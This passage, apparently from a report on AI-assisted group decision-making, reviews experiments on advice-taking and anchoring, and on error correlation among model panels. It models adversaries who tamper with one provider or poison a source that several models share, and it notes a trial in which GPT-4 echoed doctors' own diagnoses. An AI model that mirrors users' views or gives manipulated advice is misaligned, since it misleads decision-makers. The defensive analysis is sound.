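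Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more evenly distributed. The analysis of the shifts in donations was exploratory, and there was no correct split to judge them against. Still, a team that uses an AI system only to summarise its discussion should not assume that the summary is neutral. Members could check it against their own notes, particularly for proposals that only one person made.

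### AI systems that supply facts and recommendations

Zercher and colleagues tested content more directly. They asked 81 teams of students to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. Some teams could consult "Alex", a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. In one version, Alex had all the facts the team members held between them, and 67.9% of teams chose the right candidate. In another, it had only part of the information, including facts that no human member had, and recommended a wrong candidate. Of those teams, 28.6% chose correctly, almost the same as the 28.0% of teams with no chatbot.

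The teams with the partly informed chatbot discussed its facts at length and questioned its answers more often. They were right to be wary of its recommendation, but they also made poor use of its facts, which were true and needed to find the best candidate. Zercher and colleagues suggest that members distrusted these facts because no colleague could confirm them.

A briefing written from documents will usually resemble the partly informed chatbot, because it lacks whatever members know but have not written down. Participants were not told how much Alex knew, and leaders often cannot tell how complete a briefing is. A list of the sources used and the people staff did not consult would at least show leaders where to look for gaps.

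The experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm an incomplete briefing can do. Guessing among four candidates would be right 25% of the time, so the unaided teams had little room to get worse. The teams with the partly informed chatbot also had two human members instead of three, and GPT-3.5 is far behind current models.

AI content can be useful even when it is imperfect. Natali et al. (2026) report that adding an AI system as an average-performing teammate improves groups, but that deliberation with peers helps people more. A briefing that leaves too little time for discussion could therefore do more harm than good.

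### What remains untested about briefings before a meeting

In all of these facilitator and chatbot experiments, the AI system was available during the discussion. None compared teams given a common briefing to read beforehand with teams given no briefing.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Their 1,173 participants discussed a public policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others wrote answers to similar questions without AI or watched an unrelated video.

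The groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions than those that had watched the video, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A language model scored the transcripts for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. The benefit came mainly from groups with members on both sides of the issue. But the chatbot asked questions instead of arguing for a position, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Every participant also read the same short policy primer, so the results cannot show what a shared briefing does.

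Researchers could test the effect of a briefing directly by giving teams a hidden profile task and randomly assigning each team a complete, incomplete or slanted briefing, or none. They could then count how many private facts members mentioned and how often teams chose the best option. They could also test whether removing the recommendation helps, and whether people trust a claim from a single source more because all their colleagues have read it. Strangers in a text chat would be a reasonable start, but results might differ considerably in a team whose chief executive has already endorsed the briefing.

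### One briefing, several briefings or a single reader

A team can give everyone the same briefing, give members different ones, or have one member read a briefing and report on it. The table uses the cost example to compare these options roughly. It shows the mean squared error of the group's average if each reader moves halfway towards the AI estimate and the AI errors are unrelated to the members' own, for AI errors with a typical size of 5 or 20.

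| Who reads what | Typical AI error of 5 | Typical AI error of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads a briefing | 80 | 80 |
| All five read the same briefing | 26 | 120 |
| Five different briefings with independent errors | 21 | 40 |
| Five different briefings with errors correlated at 0.77 | 25 | 102 |
| One member reads a briefing and the others do not | 68 | 72 |

A single briefing for everyone works well if it is accurate. It takes little work to produce, and members don't have to spend the meeting explaining the background to people who missed it. But an error does the most damage when everyone shares the same briefing, and an adversary has to corrupt only one document to reach the whole team. A shared briefing seems best suited to facts that members can check, such as dates, contract terms and past spending.

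Different briefings protect the group only to the extent that their errors differ. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77, shown in the table, between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, so changing supplier may not help much. The errors in five briefings from the same model could be even more alike.

A team could instead divide the work by subject, briefing one member on legal risks and another on finance. Each would have time to check the sources, but the team would have created its own hidden profile. Members would need to report what they found and bring the underlying documents so that colleagues could confirm facts that were new to them.

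When only one member reads the briefing, a bad briefing does less damage, but a good one also helps less. The figures in the table assume that the other four members keep their estimates after hearing the reader's report. If they all defer to the reader, much of the protection is lost, and the reader's own mistakes and preferences spread along with the briefing's. The chair is therefore a poor choice of reader. A less senior member could wait until colleagues have given their own views, then report the relevant facts and their sources, leaving out the AI system's recommendation unless someone asks for it.

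## Separating the AI briefing from the decision

A team can separate AI advice from its decision at two points. Before the meeting, each member writes down their own view of the question and only then reads the AI briefing. At the meeting, the members deliberate and decide with no AI system present, so nobody can ask a chatbot to settle an argument. The team still uses the advice, but a faulty recommendation can affect the decision only by changing views that members already hold.

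Researchers have tested the first step often, mostly on individuals. They have hardly tested the second.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists study the first step with judge-advisor experiments. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes three stages: a person makes an initial prediction, receives advice from an AI system, and makes a final decision. In one of the paper's tasks, participants read a short profile and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence, read an AI prediction with its reasons, and answered again, so comparing the two answers shows what the advice changed.

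When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a finance director expects a project to cost 100 million euros, an AI system estimates 140 million, and the director settles on 120 million. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the director ignored the advice and 1 if the director adopted it. If the director distrusted the system so much that they lowered their estimate to 90 million, the weight would be −0.25. If the AI had also estimated 100 million, the weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero, although the agreement might have made the director much more confident.

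*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. The figure was about 45% in one set of experiments on algorithmic advice, and 54% in a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI.

A high weight is not a fault in itself. The best weight depends on who is more accurate. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent and average zero, it is

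best weight = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the director's and the AI's errors are equal, the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the director's typical error is 20 million and the AI's is 10 million, the weight is 400/500, or 0.8. The mean squared error is then 80, compared with 100 if the director copied the AI and 205 at the usual weight of 0.3. So a person who gives a good adviser too little weight can do worse than one who copies the advice. The formula doesn't cover manipulated advice, because an adversary's errors all point the same way.

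### Pathologists with and without a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues measured how much AI advice influenced 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

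The AI helped on average. The experts' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown, compared with 0.57 for the experts' own earlier estimates. With the countdown, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50.

The results look worse at the point where the estimate affects treatment. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers checked whether each estimate met that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert moved an earlier estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of those switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. A board that must approve or reject a project also has a threshold, and an adviser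 can improve the board's estimates on average while moving some of them to the wrong side of it.

Those 38 harmful switches were split evenly between timed and untimed images. Their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, though each average comes from only 19 cases. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less, which gave them some protection.

The experiment's weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because someone who looks at an image a second time may get closer to the truth unaided, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate. The experiment also can't show whether experts who had just committed to an answer would have resisted the AI's influence better, because the unaided estimates were two weeks old.

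### What people read first

Anchoring is the tendency for the first piece of information people see to pull their later judgments towards it. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested whether order matters by asking 289 people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. Everyone saw an obviously wrong number and some background information, but the order varied. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the wrong number by the distance between the truth and the wrong number, so a lower score means a stronger pull. People who saw the number first scored 0.51, and those who saw it after the background scored 0.68. A second experiment found a bigger difference when people also had to remember a six-digit number. The direction of the main result is more reliable than its size, because the paper's standardised effect (0.52) does not match its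 averages, which imply about 0.8.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested a setup closer to a briefing. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash, and asked how likely they were to buy each one for a friend. Participants read the AI summary of customer reviews and then some of the reviews, or the reverse. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews had helped them more, even when the summary had changed their answers more.

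Choosing a dog leash is very different from deciding to close a plant, so this evidence is weak. But reading some of the original documents before the AI summary takes so little effort that weak evidence may be enough to justify it. A minister with 20 minutes for a file could spend the first ten on two or three of the original documents and then read the AI summary.

### Making people answer first

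Designers of decision aids use the term "cognitive forcing" for any step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where the steps include checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI advice, the simplest version is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

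*To Trust or to Think* (2021), the best-known experiment on the subject, compared ordinary explanations of an AI's recommendations with designs meant to make people think about them. One design made people answer first, another made them wait for the advice, and a third made them ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance significantly more than the explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so a rule that everyone must answer first may be least useful to the people most prone to overreliance.

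Answering before seeing the AI's advice protects people from deferring to it only if they are confident in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a person's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's. The least confident people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident switched 36% of the time. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for whether the person or the AI was right, but it comes from only 27 people and an analysis the researchers had not planned. It suggests that a confident chief executive who answers first may dismiss good advice.

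The most direct test of whether to see the AI's analysis before or after forming a view comes from medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

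| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two groups who used AI could easily be due to chance. But the group that saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score a doctor would act on, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance. Answering before seeing the advice therefore seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was good and nobody had tampered with it. The trial did not include deliberately bad advice, so it could not test whether answering first protects against it, which is the main reason to take the precaution.

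It also exposed a mistake that leaders could easily make. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told the model to disregard those answers, but in a sample of 29 such cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. A doctor who saw their own diagnoses repeated in the AI's list would have been falsely reassured. Members who commit to a view should write it on paper or in a file the AI system can't read, and should not hint at it in their question to the system.

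A written view should also be easy to abandon. People defend positions they have announced, so it seems wiser to collect first views privately, as a number or a ranking, with a rough level of confidence and a note of what would change the writer's mind. The note can also list facts that only the writer knows, which gives the team some defence against the common-knowledge effect, and it will be useful if anyone reviews the decision later.

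### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Sibony and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo set out a fuller procedure in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019. They called it the mediating assessments protocol because separate assessments come between the evidence and the final choice. It turns Kahneman's advice to treat options like job candidates into an agenda. For the board weighing an acquisition, it would run roughly as follows.

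1. The board agrees on a short list of questions that should determine the decision, such as how serious the legal risks are.
2. A different analyst or small team answers each question from the evidence, without seeing the other answers. Where possible they compare the deal with similar ones, for example by placing it in the cheapest quarter of recent acquisitions in the industry.
3. At the meeting, the board takes the questions one at a time. Members privately rate the deal on that question, discuss their differences and rate it again.
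4. When all the ratings are on the table, and not before, members use their intuition and discuss whether to buy.

In the first step, an AI system could suggest questions that members missed, once they have written their own lists. It fits most naturally in the second step, where analysts need facts. Each analyst would ask the system one narrow question in a separate conversation, without mentioning what the board hopes to do, and would make a provisional rating before asking for the system's. This makes it harder for a favourable view of the whole deal to influence the answer on legal risk. It would not stop an adversary who had corrupted the model or a document that several analysts use.

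The first three steps should not include an overall recommendation, because the protocol is meant to keep members from reaching a conclusion too early. A board that wants a recommendation could have the secretary keep it sealed until members have recorded a provisional vote.

The evidence for the protocol is mostly indirect. Hiring research has repeatedly found that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, but no published experiment seems to have compared boards that use the whole protocol with boards that don't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports relevant results for 122 low-confidence questions. When people saw the model's leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right but did not improve significantly on those it had got wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each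 question, without seeing the model's answers, showed no such imbalance. This supports keeping AI conclusions away from people who are judging one component of a decision, though it is little evidence of how well a board would put the components together.

### Estimate-talk-estimate and the Delphi method

The third step of the protocol includes a method, estimate-talk-estimate, that a team can use on its own. Each member writes down an estimate, the group discusses the reasons for its differences, and each member then privately writes a second estimate. The chair takes the average or the median (the middle value) of the second estimates.

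It is a short form of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a full Delphi exercise, the members never meet. They send written estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who returns an anonymous summary. Members then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers change little. Because the summary is anonymous, a junior official and a minister can disagree without either knowing that the other holds the opposing view.

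In either method, the facilitator could add an AI estimate after the first round as one more entry beside the members' own. In the earlier example of five advisers, a shared AI estimate of 130 million moved their average from 106 million to 118 million, when the true cost was 100 million. If the facilitator instead adds the AI estimate to their five original estimates, the median of the six is 108 million. This approach also reduces the benefit of accurate advice. An AI estimate of exactly 100 million would bring the average to 103 million if everyone moved halfway toward it, but the median of the six would be 104 million.

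Members will revise after seeing the AI's entry, so the final figure could move further than this. The facilitator also has to decide whether to label the entry. Members would judge an unlabelled entry on its merits, but they would also trust it as they would a colleague's, and they might reasonably object when they found out it came from a machine. Labelling seems the better default. If an AI system also writes the summary between rounds, it has a second, less visible way to affect the outcome.

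Both methods have a longer experimental record than the mediating assessments protocol. In 1973 David Gustafson and colleagues compared four ways of estimating likelihoods and found estimate-talk-estimate the most accurate, ahead of individuals, open discussion and written feedback without talk. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review reported better results for Delphi. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It beat a simple average of first estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Many of the participants were students who answered questions with known answers. These studies did not examine adding an AI estimate to the rounds.

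### Deliberating with the AI out of the room

For the second half of the practice, the team sets a time after which it takes no more AI advice. Nobody consults a chatbot at the meeting, even privately on a phone, and the team keeps automated note-takers that offer suggestions turned off. If members need a fact, they write down the question, and a staff member brings back the answer with its source after a break.

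The argument for separating the AI briefing from the decision is mostly inference. A question typed in the middle of a dispute is likely to be slanted toward the view of whoever types it, and nobody present has time to check the reply. The pathologists gave AI estimates more weight under time pressure. If the reply arrives just before a vote, everyone also sees it at once, and no independent second round follows.

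A chess experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues complicates the matter. About 300 players, 36 of them with master titles, played full games with AI help. At some critical moments, the AI showed some players the best move and told others only that the position was important. Showing the move helped more immediately, but those players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, when they had no help. Players who had received only an alert played better on those later moves. For expert players, the alerts gave over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move.

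A team that reads a firm AI recommendation in the morning and deliberates without AI in the afternoon is in much the same position as the chess players who had seen the best move. Its members may not have done the thinking they now need. The briefing might work better if it left out the recommendation and flagged the most important assumptions, such as a sales forecast's reliance on one customer. This approach suits chess unusually well, though, because players can see the whole board, whereas a leader warned about a sales forecast may have no way to examine it.

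Leaving AI out of the discussion also means giving up whatever it could add. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested worked during the discussion and helped groups choose the best candidate. A team could allow a tool that only invites quiet members to speak and exclude any that offers facts or opinions, but that compromise is as untested as a complete ban.

### When the AI is better than the people

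The main objection to separation is that the AI may be a better judge than the team. If so, every step that weakens the AI's influence makes decisions worse whenever nobody is trying to deceive the team.

The strongest evidence comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate before settling on an answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The comparison on the hard cases somewhat overstates the system's advantage. According to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, TechCrunch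 objected that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. That objection is harder to apply to the emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on actual emergency-room cases.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, covering many kinds of task, and pooled the results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found a similar pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. It also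 found that combining the two tended to help when the human was the stronger partner and to hurt when the AI was. So a leader who takes good AI advice and then adjusts it using their own judgment may, on average, be making it worse.

Even so, the pooled results don't support handing decisions over to AI. They vary enormously between experiments. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better than the rest, which fits the logic of the mediating assessments protocol, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. The experiments also needed an agreed measure of performance. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, but a decision to merge two ministries involves priorities that can't be marked correct or incorrect, and nobody has shown that an AI system outperforms a competent cabinet at weighing them. The objection has much more force for the factual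 parts of such a decision, such as what the merger will cost.

People who answer first can still benefit from the AI's advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice gained seven points after seeing it. They scored lower than doctors who saw the AI at the start, but by less than seven points.

### How much manipulation it takes to change the answer

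Whether a team should accept that loss depends on how often someone manipulates the advice. Suppose sound AI advice is right 90% of the time, people alone are right 70% of the time, and manipulated advice always misleads. If an adversary manipulates a share *m* of the cases, a team that always follows the AI is right in 0.9 × (1 − *m*) of them. That is better than 0.7 as long as

*m* < 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 22%

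The limit rises with the AI's advantage. It would be 57% with Microsoft's figures for the hardest cases, and 14% if we treat the scores from Everett's trial as success rates. Corrupting even 14% of answers would be a major success for an adversary, so on this reasoning a team with a good AI system should nearly always follow its advice.

This reasoning fails when the adversary can choose which decisions to target, as with the merger in the earlier example. Suppose a minister makes 200 decisions a year, and four of them carry half the total stakes. An adversary manipulates the AI's advice on only those four. That is 2% of decisions, far below the 22% limit, and a minister who follows the AI will still be right about 88% of the time. But the correct decisions will account for only 45% of the stakes, compared with 70% for a minister who never consulted the AI. When decisions differ this much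 in importance, the limit has to apply to the share of the stakes that an adversary can affect.

The minister could follow the AI on the 196 routine decisions and ignore it on the four big ones. As a middle course on the big ones, the team could answer first, compare its answer with the AI's, and investigate any disagreement. Suppose each decision has two options, the team's errors are independent of the AI's, and investigating leads the team to the right option 80% of the time. With sound advice, the team and the AI are both right in 63% of cases and disagree in 34%, so the team ends up right in 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.8, or about 90%. With manipulated advice, they disagree whenever the team was right at first, which is 70% of the time, so the team ends up right in 0.70 × 0.8, or 56%.

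| What the minister does | Share of the stakes decided correctly, no manipulation | The same, if an adversary manipulates the four big decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses AI | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows the AI | 90% | 45% |
| Follows the AI on routine decisions, ignores it on the four | 80% | 80% |
| Follows the AI on routine decisions, answers first and investigates disagreements on the four | 90% | 73% |

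Ignoring the AI on the big decisions loses ten points in an ordinary year and saves 35 in a bad one, so it is worth doing only if the chance of such an attack is above 22%. A minister can't estimate that chance from the AI's track record. Answering first and investigating reduces accuracy very little in an ordinary year and still avoids most of the damage in a bad one, so it is easier to defend when the risk is unknown. But it takes time, because the team would have to investigate about a third of its big decisions even when nothing was wrong.

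The numbers depend on the investigation. If it finds the right option less than about 79% of the time, the team would do better in an ordinary year by taking the AI's answer. If the investigation consists of asking the same AI system again, an adversary who has corrupted the AI has also corrupted the investigation. The first answers also have to be the members' own. If a member asked a chatbot the night before, the AI's view is counted as the team's.

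An adversary who learns which decisions get this treatment can target the largest ones that don't. The minister could also give it to a few randomly chosen routine decisions each month, so that no decision is certain to be exempt.

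## Asking several AI models for independent opinions

A leader who doubts one AI system's answer can ask several others the same question. This is inexpensive and improves accuracy if the systems make different mistakes. In most tests, though, the leading models have tended to make the same mistakes, and in one test a panel of nine was worth only about two independent opinions.

### The jury theorem

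In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why several advisers can be better than one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and equally good advisers are each right more than half the time and make their errors independently. The majority is then right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows.

If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine such advisers, the figure is 90.1%.

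If three identical advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time, because they are always right or wrong together. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if three independent advisers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more advisers lowers that figure further. This could happen on a question where most of the advisers believe the same popular misconception.

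### Counting independent opinions

Most real panels fall somewhere between independent and identical. The effective number of opinions is how many fully independent opinions a panel is worth once its members' shared errors are counted:

effective number of opinions = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of advisers and *r* is the mean error correlation, the average correlation between the errors of each pair of advisers. This correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

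The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys. If each adviser's errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the squared noise in the average of *k* advisers is *s*² × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*. For *n* independent advisers, it is *s*² / *n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

At a correlation of 0.391, three models are worth about 1.7 independent opinions (3 / 1.782), and nine are worth about 2.2 (9 / 4.128). The table gives the effective number for this and other correlations, most of them from the studies below.

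| Models asked | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.391 | *r* = 0.56 | *r* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Any number, at most | no limit | 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The formula leaves out any constant bias that the advisers share, because correlation measures how errors vary around their average. For example, the effective number would not reflect the bias in Spiro's forecasting study, where all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

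### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

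Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A leader who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore be choosing models that make unusually similar errors.

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Sometimes the models gave the same answer because the question was flawed.

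Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the number of independent opinions a whole panel provides. The nine models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people who had judged the same pair. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent opinions. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

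The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. That was better than its average member, at about 68%, but no better than its best one, at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar tasks, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel therefore gives some protection against picking a poor model, but a team that already knows which model is best for its kind of question may gain nothing by adding others.

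*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI-written answers. Its main panel of ten "judges" consisted of five small models, each prompted in two ways. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent opinions.

The study also tested three much newer and stronger models: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they counted as about 1.4 independent opinions. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only about one percentage point better than their average.

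A more independent group of models can be less accurate, however. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of independent opinions rose to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models alone.

The effective number can also be falsely reassuring. In one test, the researchers changed the answer key so that a group of models with a shared weakness would be wrong together. The effective number calculated from the models' votes was then 6.0 instead of 3.4, even though the majority had become less reliable.

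### Forecasts by newer models

Comparing sentences is very different from advising a cabinet. Forecasting is closer, and events eventually show who was right.

Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, which would make the three together worth only about 1.2 independent opinions. That figure probably overstates how similar their judgments are, because each error is the gap between a forecast and the same yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted.

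In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions, such as whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model they had trained for forecasting. The best combination took two forecasts from the smaller model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

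Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could take its place. The researchers, who work at a forecasting company, chose the best combination and scored it on the same questions, so its advantage might shrink on new ones.

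*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found even less variety. Seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches correlated at 0.943, and averaging them barely improved on a typical model. Good forecasters should agree when a strong team plays a weak one, so this correlation between forecasts can't be used as the error correlation in the formula.

Averaging the models' answers can still help. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, groups of models can approach the accuracy of human crowds even when the individual models lag behind. A weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can improve the average more than a stronger one that makes the same errors as the rest.

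There seem to be no comparable figures for policy decisions. Calculating the correlation between models' errors requires a right answer to each question, and a decision to close a plant or raise a tax seldom has one.

### How people use several AI opinions

The person who makes a decision using a panel's answers may not combine them well. Tsuchiya and Baba studied this with 348 people, 260 of whom took part in the comparison of panel sizes. Besides the income task described earlier, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Each person saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers before giving a final answer.

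With three advisers instead of one, people's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size made no clear difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task.

Unanimous advice led to overreliance. On the income task, people who had been right at first kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three advisers wrongly disagreed, compared with 60% when only two did. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. A single dissenter in a panel of five also made people less likely to follow the majority on two of the tasks. But when the five split three to two, people became less confident, and the advice did not improve their accuracy.

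Each of these advisers was a small decision tree, much simpler than a chatbot, that was right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o wrote their explanations. The researchers chose trees that differed from one another. Commercial chatbots may agree more often, including when they are wrong, which would make overreliance on their agreement a bigger problem. The participants were Japanese crowdworkers judging strangers' profiles, so the best panel size for a board could be different.

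Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that someone could copy an AI adviser many times to create an "artificial majority". A board might create one by accident if its legal, financial and strategy assistants all ran on the same model under different names. Before counting their matching answers as three independent opinions, the secretary should find out which model each assistant uses.

### Tools that consult several models

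Several companies now sell this practice as a product feature. In March 2026 Microsoft added two multi-model features to Researcher, its AI research assistant, which Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) took as a sign of where the industry is heading. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post by gauravanand (2026), explains how they work. With Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a third "judge" model summarises where the reports agree and differ. With Critique, one model writes a draft and another reviews it. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a similar tool that combines the answers of three models, according to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*.

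Microsoft tells users that comparing the reports lets them choose "with higher confidence". In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people became more confident when their advisers agreed, but also worse at resisting wrong advice. A leader who reads only the summary is also relying on one model again. Reading the relevant passages in both full reports would avoid this.

Microsoft reports that Critique improved factual accuracy by 2.58 points over the single-model version on 100 research tasks, with larger gains in depth and presentation. Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, graded the results. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrate less accurate models, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. A reviewing model can miss errors for the same reason, though it may still notice a missing source or an unanswered part of the question.

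### Tampering with one provider and poisoning a shared source

An adversary's best attack changes when a leader consults several models. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time without interference. Suppose also that a model always gives the wrong answer if an adversary has tampered with it or if it relies on a poisoned source.

| Situation | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong |
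|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, independent errors | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| No attack, errors correlated at 0.56 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Adversary tampers with one provider | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Adversary poisons a source both models rely on | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Consulting a model from a second provider is a good defence against tampering with the first. Used alone, the tampered model would mislead the leader every time, but the two models' answers differ 90% of the time, which gives staff a reason to investigate.

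Counting votes instead of investigating would waste much of this protection. If an adversary controls one of three models, the majority is right only when both other models are right. If their errors are independent, that happens 81% of the time, which is worse than asking one sound model.

A second provider gives no protection against a poisoned source if both models rely on it. Their agreement then makes the false answer more convincing. The table shows this worst case, but one of the models might detect that the document contradicts other evidence. No published experiment seems to have directly tested how often a second model would catch a source that misled the first.

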